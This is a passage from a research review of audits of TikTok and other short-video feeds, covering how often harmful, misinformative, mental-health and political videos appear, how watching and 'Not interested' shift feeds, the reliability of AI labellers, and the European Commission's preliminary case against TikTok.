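A rate below zero is impossible, so Gemini's false-alarm rate in the April feed must have been lower than the 12.6% measured in the test. At 12.6%, it would have flagged about that share of the April videos even if all of them were harmless, but it flagged only 6.9%. Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring error rates on videos drawn in the same way as the ones being counted, but Saffari and Pierri's test videos did not come from a single feed or period.

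The correction also magnifies small errors. Gemini's recall minus its false-alarm rate is only 0.39, so a one-point error in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by about 2.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when this difference is small. Both formulas raise all twelve winter rates, which suggests that Gemini undercounted harmful videos in those feeds, but neither gives a reliable count of those it missed.

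False alarms matter most for rare content. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a rule, and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. About half of the flagged content then breaks no rule. If Gemini wrongly put one video in 200 in the integrity category, those mistakes would make up more than half of the category's 0.8% share.

Even a much more accurate labeller has this problem. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one to find videos that could harm teenagers on Douyin and its Chinese rival Kwai. On a test set in which half of the videos were harmful, it was right about 94% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless videos. But in a comparison of new accounts, it flagged only 2.65% of the videos on Douyin, fewer than it would be expected to flag if all of them were harmless. The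 true share of harmful videos could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3%.

### Accounts that skip every video

Saffari and Pierri's script skipped to the next video after half a second to a second. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments and found that watch time influenced the feed more than likes or follows did. Saffari and Pierri's accounts seemed to dislike every video and gave almost no other signal through watch time, so their feeds may differ from those of a new user who stops to watch a few videos.

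Saffari and Pierri describe their findings as upper bounds on what the recommender can show accounts that follow simple rules of behaviour. But an account trained to show an interest in violence could see more of it than one that skips every video.

Results also vary between accounts that behave identically. Mosnar and colleagues found that the hashtags of videos shown to two such accounts overlapped by only 10% on average. Three accounts per combination is therefore a small sample, even if they collect thousands of videos.

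TikTok may also treat automated accounts differently. It banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their study and 15 more afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers could not run their test there. Saffari and Pierri had no such widespread failures, but they used a VPN to make their accounts appear to be in each country and could not rule out that TikTok treated these accounts differently.

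### Why other studies found lower rates

Two other studies of new accounts found much lower rates of harmful content, and their results differed on whether younger users see more of it. Xue and colleagues ran 20 TikTok accounts registered in Italy, ten with a stated age of 13 and ten just over 18. For most accounts that only scrolled, fewer than 10% of the videos were harmful. The median was 2.3% for the younger accounts and 3.4% for the adult ones, though two of the younger accounts reached about 14% and 25%.

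Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, compared accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels by scrolling through 300 videos on each account. On TikTok, 7.8% of the videos shown to the age-13 accounts were harmful, compared with 5.7% for the age-18 accounts. On YouTube, the rates were 15% and 8.2%.

| Study | Apps | Who labelled, and from what | Time per video | Harmful share of feed |
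|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok | AI model, from frames, caption and transcript | 0.5–1 second | 22.5–48.6% (winter) |
| Xue and colleagues | TikTok | AI model, from the written description | 10–20 seconds | 2.3% and 3.4% (medians) |
| Eltaher and colleagues | TikTok, Shorts, Reels | People, from the video | About 20 seconds | 5.7–15% |

Xue and colleagues used the same 13 categories as Saffari and Pierri, so different definitions cannot explain much of the gap between their Italian results. A more likely reason is that Xue and colleagues' labeller, GPT-4o, was given only the written descriptions. A dangerous stunt captioned "wait for it" would look harmless. In Saffari and Pierri's tests, Gemini found 52% of the harmful videos with frames but only 34% from the caption and transcript. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, found 13% from text.

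Xue and colleagues' check also suggests that GPT-4o missed many harmful videos. Three people labelled 100 videos, half from feeds and half from searches, and found 41 harmful ones. At its rates of about 3% for feeds and 28% for searches, GPT-4o would have flagged only about 16 in such a sample. Scaling up the medians by the same ratio gives about 6% to 9%, which is still far below Saffari and Pierri's winter rates for Italy but similar to their April rates for the Italian 19- and 40-year-old accounts. The rates for those accounts therefore changed between winter and April by about as much as the remaining gap between the two studies.

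Eltaher and colleagues had people watch the videos, which avoids this problem, but their definition of harmful was broad. Nearly all the videos they counted as harmful were of low severity, a level that includes comedians joking about sensitive subjects. Their procedure could miss harmful videos, because a second person checked a video only if the first had called it harmful. They also skipped videos that were not in English.

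The age difference in their TikTok results is weak evidence, because with 300 videos per account, chance could easily produce a gap of two points. The YouTube gap is harder to explain by chance in the choice of videos, but the study used only one scroll-only account of each age on each app, and accounts that behave identically can receive different feeds. Xue and colleagues found a slightly lower median for younger accounts, and Saffari and Pierri's results show no consistent pattern with age.

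Eltaher and colleagues also report that the TikTok account with a listed age of 13 was shown its first harmful video after 3 minutes and 49 seconds. This adds little to the overall rate, because at 20 seconds per video and a rate of 7.8%, the expected wait is a little over four minutes.

How researchers combine human labels can matter as much as who does the labelling. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) studied short videos shown in 2023 to 396 profiles that varied in age, gender and race. Several people judged whether each video was unsuitable for children under 13, and the average score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers counted a video as problematic if even one person flagged it, and 651 of the 1,676 videos whose captions they analysed (39%) met that standard.

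### Violence and falsehood in the other studies

Eltaher and colleagues also give figures for violence and misinformation. The table shows the rates for accounts that only scrolled, with all severity levels combined.

| App | Violent and criminal behaviour, age 13 | Age 18 | Misinformation, age 13 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.3% |
| YouTube Shorts | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
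| Instagram Reels | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

The first category leaves out some violence, because graphic scenes are counted under "sensitive and mature themes", along with nudity and animal abuse. Those themes made up another 3.3% of the TikTok feed for 13-year-olds. If all of those videos were violent, violence would make up 4.5% of the feed, so the actual share was probably between 1% and 5%. The misinformation rates come from a handful of videos, too few to show a difference between ages or apps.

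Zhou and colleagues report lower figures for Douyin and Kwai, partly because they counted only harmful videos that feature or target teenagers. Their labeller classed 799 of 168,165 videos (0.5%) as glorifying youth violence, a category that includes staged fights and bullying. News footage of adults fighting would not count.

Exposure can also change quickly, as their study shows. In July 2025, the labeller flagged 14.6% of the videos shown to one new account. In October, after a government crackdown on content harmful to minors, it flagged 2.9%. The share fell similarly for a second account, which had liked and followed some ordinary content. Subtracting the expected false alarms still leaves a large fall. There was no comparison group outside the crackdown, so other changes to the apps may have contributed.

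The rates of false information in these feeds are far below the 25% that Science Feedback reported for TikTok, but that figure covers only posts on five contested subjects. The labellers in the test-account studies were also not professional fact-checkers, so they may have missed false claims that a specialist would recognise.

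## How watching, liking and searching change the feed

Saffari and Pierri's test accounts skipped every video, which gave TikTok almost no information for personalizing their feeds. Other researchers use accounts that show an interest in a topic, then measure how much the feed shifts toward it. The topics are mostly mental health, body image, politics or hobbies. Few of the studies deal directly with violence or false claims, though one audit covers vaccines, climate change and the flat-earth theory.

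### How quickly one interest fills the feed

Kaplan and colleagues tested three topics on TikTok's mobile app: cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. A comparison account skipped everything. Sports betting made up 44.5% of the feed for the account that watched betting videos and 1.5% for the comparison account. The median user in Zannettou and colleagues' viewing records would get through 200 videos in a little over two days.

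Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran a longer test on mental health. They set up 30 new accounts with US internet addresses, ran them from 1 to 7 January 2026, and recorded 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, each account made two searches and watched seven videos from each. After that it only scrolled, through about 40 videos a day. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each video concerned mental health, and the account then followed one of three scripts:

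- Engaged accounts watched mental-health videos for about 32 seconds and all others for about 7.
- Avoidant accounts did the reverse.
- Passive accounts watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds.

No account liked a video or followed anyone, so after the first day the scripts differed only in watch time. All the accounts began with similar amounts of mental-health content. The amount fell sharply on the second day for the avoidant and passive accounts, but kept rising for several days for the engaged accounts before levelling off. Over the week, the engaged accounts saw an average of about 18 mental-health videos a day, the avoidant accounts 4 or 5, and the passive accounts 6 to 8.

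| Study and topic | Share of feed, engaged accounts | Share of feed, comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Jamie and colleagues, mental health | about 45% | 11–13% (avoidant), 16–20% (passive) |
| Kaplan and colleagues, cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Kaplan and colleagues, fitness | 38% | 1.5% |
| Kaplan and colleagues, sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |

Jamie and colleagues ran ten accounts on each script, and the gap between engaged and other accounts is wide enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. They also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, because mental-health videos never disappeared from it. The evidence for this is weaker, since every account had searched and there was no comparison group. Their definition of mental-health content is also broad, including coping strategies and general well-being. Cooking made up 8.5% of the feed even for an account that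 had shown no interest in it, so mental-health videos might make up a similar share without any search.

In each study, the same AI model chose which videos an account watched and counted them. If the model mistook motivational clips for mental-health videos, the account would watch them and receive more of them, and the model would add them to the total. This is a bigger concern for Jamie and colleagues' figures, because their model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.77 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect labeller. Kaplan and colleagues' model matched human labels about 95% of the time.

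### Searching for help and searching in distress

Half of Jamie and colleagues' accounts searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely". The other half searched for help, using "depression help" and "mental health advice". The type of search made little difference to how many mental-health videos appeared. But among engaged accounts, those that had searched for help saw more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had searched for distress phrases saw more potentially harmful ones. Potentially harmful videos, including videos about suicide and self-harm, appeared under every script and after both kinds of search.

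"Potentially harmful" here covers any video that could normalise harmful behaviour, spread misinformation or make distress worse. The largest groups were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", which usually means insisting on cheerfulness in a way that dismisses real distress. Videos about suicide and self-harm were slightly less common. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for identifying potentially harmful videos was 0.65. If its precision and recall were about equal, roughly a third of the videos it flagged did not belong in the category, and it missed roughly a third of those that did.

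Jamie and colleagues infer that TikTok treats asking for help and expressing distress as the same interest in mental health. But their test gave the searches little chance to affect the feed. Each account searched twice on one day, watched 14 of the results, and then scrolled through about 280 videos over the week, reacting to them by the same script whatever search terms it had used. A person who kept looking for help might get a different feed. Still, the result fits that of Saffari and Pierri, whose accounts found many harmful videos by searching, after which their feeds returned to about the earlier rate.

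### Skipping videos and tapping "Not interested"

A user who wants less of a topic can skip its videos or mark them "Not interested". The "Not interested" button is easy to miss because users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video to see it. To compare the two options, Kaplan and colleagues copied accounts by recording the data that an account sent to TikTok while videos played, then sending the same data from new accounts. Each copy started with the same viewing history as the original, and its feed was about as strongly personalised.

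In a first test on cooking, account copies that kept watching cooking videos had feeds that were 30.5% cooking. The share was 16% for copies that skipped these videos and 4.75% for copies that tapped "Not interested", about the same as for an account with no history. The copies that tapped "Not interested" had watched each cooking video first, so the tap affected the feed more than the watching did.

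The researchers then ran the comparison five times for each topic. Choosing "Not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, with no clear difference in the other 5. After 200 videos, some of the accounts went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if such an account saw significantly more of the topic than one that was still rejecting it.

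| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the accounts stopped objecting to unwanted topics and also started watching them again, so it did not test whether topics return when a user only stops objecting, as the abstract could suggest. A feed that brings a topic back after renewed viewing is responding to interest as it did originally. The finding matters more for someone trying to give up gambling or diet videos, since a brief lapse can bring the topic back. Even so, "Not interested" prevented a detectable return of the topic in two thirds of the runs.

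Jamie and colleagues' avoidant accounts influenced their feeds only through watch time. They received far fewer mental-health videos than the engaged accounts did, but about the same proportion of those videos was potentially harmful. Avoiding the topic therefore reduced the number of potentially harmful videos in the feed.

### Vaccines, climate change, the flat earth and US politics

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, come closest to testing how engaging with false claims changes the feed. They ran 68 accounts through proxy servers that made them appear to be in the United States, most in September 2025 and four in January 2026. An account searched for its topic and watched 25 videos that took its assigned side, for example videos claiming that vaccines cause harm. A day later it began scrolling the For You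 feed for up to an hour a day. It watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its interest and skipped the rest after a second or two. GPT-4.1 classified videos as matching or not based on their descriptions and sound.

The first 32 accounts showed an interest in both cooking and one disputed topic. Videos matching their interests soon made up about 70% of the feed, but almost all of these were about cooking. After three days, each account watched 25 more videos on its disputed topic, but this changed the feed very little.

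Another 32 accounts, eight per topic, started with the disputed topic alone. They still watched and liked any cooking videos that came up later. The table shows how many videos on the disputed topic each group of eight saw in 15 days.

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Political videos were common from early on and remained more common than cooking videos throughout. Climate and vaccine videos almost disappeared, although the accounts had just watched and liked 25 of them. The accounts that had started with anti-vaccine videos saw an average of only about two vaccine videos each over the whole period. Some of the 126 videos identified as being about vaccines may not have been, because GPT-4.1's mistakes in identifying topics were all false positives.

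The feed can also reinforce a false belief, such as the flat-earth theory. Nearly all the flat-earth videos went to the accounts that had started with videos by believers, and most of these videos supported the theory. They became more frequent for several days, until cooking videos outnumbered them after about day 5.

Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok suppresses topics linked to misinformation. They note that vaccine and political hashtags are about equally popular, at 20 to 30 million uses, so popularity alone cannot explain the difference. But hashtag totals include old videos and don't measure how many recent ones are eligible for the feed. Moderators may have removed many anti-vaccine videos before the recommender could rank them. The cooking videos also gave TikTok a popular alternative to recommend to these accounts, so someone who watched anti-vaccine videos and skipped everything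 else might see more of them.

The last four accounts watched political videos from both left and right. TikTok showed them far more left-leaning than right-leaning videos, and the imbalance grew slightly over nine days. Pecher and colleagues cite an audit from the 2024 election campaign that found the opposite, a push towards right-leaning videos even for accounts that started on the left. They suggest that current events may explain their own result. These imbalances don't show how many of the videos were false.

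These results limit how far the findings on mental health apply to false information. TikTok describes the same scoring method for every subject, but an interest can fill a feed only if there are enough eligible videos. An equivalent test for violence would use accounts that watch fights or war footage to the end. News footage is plentiful and often allowed, so it could build up in the feed as politics did, while the most graphic clips might stay rare because TikTok keeps them out. This is a prediction based on how the system works, and none of these studies measured it.

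Watch time also doesn't show whether a viewer enjoyed a video or was alarmed by it. If a Muslim viewer watches a report of an attack on a mosque to the end because it is frightening, the system may treat this as interest and recommend similar videos. In this way, members of a minority could see more violence against their own group even if the recommender had no information about their religion. Testing this would require accounts that imitate this behaviour or viewing records that show it.

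### Misogyny and self-harm videos on accounts posing as boys

Two studies of accounts imitating boys or young men report a rapid move towards worse content, but both used very few accounts. *Normalizing toxicity* (Regehr, Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) used four TikTok profiles, created in August and September 2023 and based on interviews with young people who had encountered or engaged with misogyny online. The profiles represented a lonely user, one interested in mental health and neurodiversity, one interested in fitness and dating, and one who was already angry and cynical. A researcher watched TikTok on each account for an hour a day for seven days and played videos to the end if they suited the profile, but did not search, like or comment.

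The share of videos that were misogynistic rose from 13% to 56% in five days. It kept rising for the lonely and the angry profiles. For the other two profiles, milder videos about masculinity and "how women think" began to replace the openly misogynistic ones.

These percentages appear to be shares of the videos that matched each profile, not of the whole feed. The researchers recorded the matching videos and then coded those from days 2, 5 and 7. The matching rules already included themes such as male victimhood and men's rights. The rules stayed the same all week, so the rise still suggests that the mix of videos changed. But one person chose which videos to watch, and with four accounts, unusual results on one could change the percentages a lot. Misogynistic videos also range from dating advice to support for violence, so the 56% is weak evidence of how much violent content appeared.

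The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, studied "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of a more attractive appearance, sometimes by dangerous means. According to *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026), the group registered six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland for its report, *The Looks Trap*. Researchers paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building during two hours of scrolling, and analysed 6,781 recommended posts.

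The main results appear in *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a page where the Center for Countering Digital Harm asks readers to write to Congress. TikTok showed one account harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another suicide or self-harm content within five. By the second hour, one in four posts contained material that the group judged to break TikTok's rules. After the researchers simulated growing anxiety about appearance, the accounts received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations.

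As in Eltaher and colleagues' test, the time to the first harmful video is a poor measure of how common such videos are. If all six accounts scrolled for two hours and the first self-harm post appeared on one of them after five minutes, the six had been shown about 280 posts in total by then. A rate of one self-harm post in 280 would be enough to produce that result.

The one-in-four figure does not by itself show that priming made the feeds worse, because Saffari and Pierri's labeller flagged 24% to 28% of the winter feeds of accounts that had a stated age of 13 and skipped every video. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different countries and labels. The 19-fold increase is better evidence of a change because it compares the same accounts before and after the researchers changed how those accounts behaved. Its importance depends on the starting number, but the campaign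 page does not give one, so the increase could have been from 1 video to 19 or from 50 to 950.

Six primed accounts can show that TikTok's safeguards failed to keep such videos from accounts registered as 13-year-olds. Even one such failure is serious, because the rules are meant to prevent it. But the accounts can't be used to estimate how many boys see these videos, because real boys differ in what they pause on and few would pursue one theme for two hours without a break.

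*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses how to respond to each video, such as by liking, watching or skipping it. The program earns a reward when the next video is closer to a chosen topic and mood, and learns by trial and error which actions move the feed there fastest. It led TikTok to show twice as much negative mental-health content as in a control run. This measures how far a determined user could push the feed, which most people are not trying to do.

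### Whether YouTube leads viewers to extreme videos

Researchers have argued for longer about YouTube's recommendations, which appear beside or after each video. According to Pecher and colleagues, early audits found that following successive recommendations led to more extreme videos, while more recent audits found that it led towards mainstream or moderate videos that are often more popular. In a large audit of YouTube Shorts that started from videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, the recommendations soon moved to entertainment and other non-political subjects.

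Both sets of findings may have been right at the time, because YouTube could have changed its recommender in between. The findings also depend on how the tests were designed. A script that always follows the next suggestion shows where the recommendations can lead, but a viewer chooses among them and often stops watching.

The evidence on short videos suggests that recommendations mainly give people more of what they already watch. In the Shorts audit, recommendations moved away from politics even when an account had started with political videos. On TikTok, accounts that watched sports betting videos were shown a great deal more of them, while accounts with no interest in betting saw very few. The flat-earth videos also went mostly to accounts that had started with believers' videos. Recommendations could still be harmful, because a viewer's first interest can come from a few seconds of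 curiosity. Researchers also cannot use test accounts to measure how many ordinary viewers have such an interest, because they choose each account's interests themselves.

### Why the findings go out of date

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated two earlier audits of TikTok's recommender, including Boeker and Urman's. The work took five months and about nine months of staff time. One team's published code was incomplete, and the other's was no longer available. Boeker and Urman's accounts had followed a sports event held in the year of their audit, so nobody could repeat that part exactly. In at least one earlier design, accounts spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than other videos, which would signal less interest in them to the recommender.

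The app had changed as well. About one item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four was an advertisement, both far more than in the earlier audits. The overlap in hashtags between accounts that behaved identically had fallen to 10%, from 35% in Boeker and Urman's study. Watch time had replaced following a creator as the strongest influence on the feed.

Part of that reversal may come from a technical fault. Mosnar and colleagues used European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their test accounts. The records listed nearly every video watched, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app were recorded normally. If the recommender never received the follows, the test could not measure their effect. Pecher and colleagues' accounts also used the website, so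 their feeds may have responded only to what they watched, even though the accounts also liked and bookmarked videos.

The length of a test can reverse its result. In accounts that liked videos on chosen subjects, the share of videos on those subjects fell for about the first 1,000 videos, then rose above the share in accounts that watched such videos for longer. Researchers who stopped after 200 videos would have concluded that liking had no effect or even reduced the share.

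The apparent effect of location also depends on how similarity between feeds is measured. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, the feeds of accounts in different countries had about a tenth as much in common as the feeds of American accounts had with one another. On a looser measure, the overlap was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% among American accounts. Location appears to almost determine the feed on the strict measure, but to have a moderate effect on the looser one.

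Several teams have found, over several years, that feeds respond within days and that watching alone is enough to change them. The exact percentages are much less likely to hold over time. Jamie and colleagues and Pecher and colleagues ran their accounts in January 2026 or earlier, so their results cannot show how TikTok behaves in the United States once its new joint venture has retrained the recommender.

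### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, both in how it assessed the risk of a "rabbit hole effect" and in what it did to reduce that risk. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes an effect in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The case concerns videos about sadness, isolation and body image, and the harm they may do to the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. It does not address false information or violence.

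*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials argued that hundreds of such videos in a row are harmful, even if one may be harmless. If they are right, neither removing individual videos nor keeping the overall rate of banned content low would solve the problem.

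The Commission also says that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that "Not interested" stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues found that "Not interested" reduced the number of videos on a topic, but they tested it over 400 videos at most, which is four or five days of typical viewing. Both could be right if the effect fades later or differs between topics. Outsiders cannot check, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them.

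The Commission's findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond, and if the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as watch time. Officials acknowledged that other platforms similarly lead users into rabbit holes.

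Martin cites an August 2026 Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review concerning Chase Nasca, an American who took his own life at 16 in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to the review, TikTok had already developed changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of users that included his account. US senators demanded answers from the company the month the report was published.

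The review shows that TikTok considered repeated exposure enough of a problem to design changes to reduce it. It cannot show whether those changes would have altered what Nasca saw or prevented his death. If TikTok assigned users to the control group at random, it could compare their feeds with those of users who had the changes, and so measure how much the changes reduced repeated exposure for real users, which test accounts cannot do.

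## What real users' feeds contain

Test accounts cannot show what ordinary viewers see, so researchers also study real feeds. They mainly use data donation, in which users hand over their viewing records, and browser extensions that let users label the videos in their feeds as they scroll. Researchers have mostly used these methods to count political videos and news, not false or violent videos. The counts are still useful because false videos on a topic cannot make up a larger share of the feed than all videos on that topic.

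### What donated records and browser extensions miss

A donated TikTok file lists which videos a person watched and when, but not what the videos showed. Researchers have to look up each one, often months later. For *Infinite Scroll* (2026), the British research company Revealing Reality collected seven teenagers' records for January 2026 and analysed the videos in April and May. Its content analysis leaves out any video that had disappeared or become private by then. Because moderators remove videos that break the rules, violent videos and false claims are more likely to be missing than recipes, and a donated record can understate how many of them a person saw.

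Looking up the videos is also slow. For *What the Tech Giants don’t want you to know* (2025), a study for the Danish government, the consultancy Analysis & Numbers collected records donated by 97 TikTok users, covering 5.3 million different videos. TikTok's research interface gave details of only 20,000 videos a day, so the researchers used automated accounts to visit the links. They obtained details for about 35% of the views. They also received 104 donations from Instagram users but could not analyse those feeds, because Instagram's files list the posts that users liked, not everything they saw.

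People who donate their data may differ from those who refuse. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of them never replied to the team, so at most 14% of those invited donated. People who watch a lot of violent or extremist material may be especially reluctant to share their viewing history.

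A browser extension records each video while it is on the screen, so it captures videos that are later deleted. But it works only in a desktop browser, and most people watch TikTok on a phone. Labelling also changes how people watch, because a user who stops to explain each choice spends longer on videos they would normally skip. This may change what the recommender shows next.

### How much of the feed Americans consider political

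For *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an extension to study the TikTok feeds of 366 American adults between July and September 2023. Each participant logged in to their own account, scrolled through at least 40 videos in the For You feed, and marked each one as explicitly political, implicitly political or neither, with a short explanation. The researchers did not define "political" because they wanted to know what users considered political.

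The participants labelled 15,154 videos, counting a video once for each person who labelled it. On average, they considered 16.85% of their feeds political, but this share varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Pooling all the labels gives a share of 15.6%, which differs from the average because some people labelled more videos than others.

The most common subjects in the explanations were gender and sexuality (13% of political videos), race (11%), police (9%), the economy (8%) and crime (6%). Some of these videos may have been violent, since the explanations include "Police body cam footage" and "News story of a murder". Crime came up in about 1% of all labelled videos (6% of the 15.6% that were political). This is not an estimate of violent content, because a video about crime may not show violence, and a participant who saw a street fight might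 not have called it political.

Greenfield and colleagues then tested whether some groups saw more political videos than others. The table shows the differences after adjusting for the other characteristics. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if none existed.

| Characteristic | Difference in political share of feed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | 3 points lower | below 0.001 |
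| One step more interested in politics (seven-step scale) | 1.5 points higher | 0.011 |
| Men compared with women | 3 points lower | 0.129 |
| One step more conservative (seven-step scale) | 0.7 points lower | 0.142 |
| Asian compared with White | 5.4 points lower | 0.100 |
| Black compared with White | 3 points lower | 0.370 |
| Mixed compared with White | 0.8 points lower | 0.840 |

Only age and interest in politics had a clear association with the political share of a feed. In a simpler analysis, Greenfield and colleagues' table shows that Asian participants saw less political content than White participants, by 6.7 points (p = 0.041), although the paper's text says they saw more. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers took interest in politics into account.

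There was no clear difference between Black and White participants' feeds, but only about 32 participants were Black, too few to show that the feeds were alike. The published figures imply a margin of error from about 10 points lower than White participants to 4 points higher, so a large difference in either direction is possible.

The researchers also ran 16 tests on specific subjects. Women and liberals mentioned gender and sexuality more often when they explained why a video was political. Participants' race had no clear association with how often they mentioned race, crime, guns, prisons or the police. These tests covered about 2,000 political videos, too few to detect modest differences on the rarer subjects.

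### How often two users agree about the same video

Differences between groups could arise because TikTok showed them different videos or because they judged similar videos differently. To separate these explanations, Greenfield and colleagues looked at 1,825 videos that at least two participants had seen. For 78% of them, everyone who saw the video agreed on whether it was political.

Most of this agreement was about videos that nobody considered political. Everyone who saw them called 1,291 of the videos non-political. At least one person called the other 534 political, but viewers were unanimous on only 135 of those, about a quarter, and split on the other 399. People also often gave different reasons for calling a video political. Among 228 videos that at least two people had called political, the explanations matched poorly for 68%, although the researchers set a high standard for a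 match.

A study that asked users to label false or violent videos could have the same problem. If one group reported more violence, its members might have seen more of it or might have used a broader definition of violence. Trained coders or fact-checkers would need to judge each video as well. Greenfield and colleagues asked survey participants whether they had ever seen false, misleading or biased videos on TikTok, but they do not report the answers.

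### Politics and news in German feeds

In the largest donation study of political content, *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users*, Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues (2026) analysed the viewing histories of 624 people from the two months before the February 2025 federal election. On average, about 5% of the videos were political, and that share rose towards election day. The share from established news organisations stayed at about 1%.

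*TikTok Users’ Encounters with Political Content during the 2025 German Federal Election* (Bruns, 2025) is a media researcher's summary of a conference talk on the project. Most of the political videos mentioned a party but did not come from a party's own account. Political content surged after the centre-right CDU accepted votes from the far-right AfD in parliament, so a two-month average does not show the large changes within that period.

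The gap between 5% in Germany and 16.85% in the United States may come largely from different definitions of "political". Greenfield and colleagues' participants called only 5.8% of videos explicitly political, close to the German figure. The German newspaper Stuttgarter Zeitung, a partner in the donation project, used a narrower measure than Wedel and colleagues and got a lower result.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
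|---|---|
| US users: explicitly or implicitly political | 16.85% |
| US users: explicitly political | 5.8% |
| German feeds: political in any of several ways, mostly by mentioning a party | about 5% |
| German feeds: videos with a political hashtag | 3.7% |
| German feeds: established news organisations | about 1% |

Established news accounts supplied about 1% of the videos in these users' feeds, so violent videos from those accounts could have made up at most about 1% of the feed, or roughly one video a day for someone who watched 90. That figure does not include any copies of the same footage posted by other accounts.

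### Whether TikTok favoured extreme politics

Wedel and colleagues found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme political content. Most of the political videos users saw matched their stated preferences, and populist or right-wing videos did not appear disproportionately often.

The sample was poorly suited to finding such a bias among right-wing users because it included few AfD voters. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung, about 80% of the donors voted for the Greens or the Left Party, and most were women, aged 20 to 30 and well educated. They volunteered after seeing appeals in the media.

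Viewing histories also don't show whether the recommender selected a video or the user sought it out. The men in the sample saw about twice as many political videos on TikTok as the women, but they also followed more party accounts. The recommender may have shown them more political videos because of those follows, or the men may have found some of the videos through the accounts.

Researchers using test accounts have reached different conclusions about the same election. Democracy Reporting International, an organisation that monitors election campaigns online, found that TikTok and Instagram prioritised extreme right-wing content regardless of users' interests. Bruns describes two earlier German studies that used automated accounts. One found that TikTok recommended AfD content more than any other party's, while the other found this only for right-leaning users.

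These results could all be accurate. A new account's recommendations may depend heavily on which political videos are popular, and AfD videos may have been the most popular. The donors' long, mostly left-leaning viewing histories could have outweighed that popularity. According to Bruns's account of the talk, the AfD was prominent among the videos in the donors' feeds that mentioned a party. But some of those videos may have attacked the AfD, so this does not show that TikTok promoted the party to the donors.

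### News and politics in American test accounts

Test accounts also received little news in the United States during the 2024 election. For *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 accounts with different interests and recorded more than 217,000 distinct videos. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics averaged fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 other political videos per session. Ordinary users posted far more of the election videos than news organisations did.

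By contrast, Pecher and colleagues' accounts that started with US politics each received about 43 political videos a day in September 2025. The two teams may have counted different things as political. Their accounts also behaved differently, and TikTok's treatment of politics may have changed after the election.

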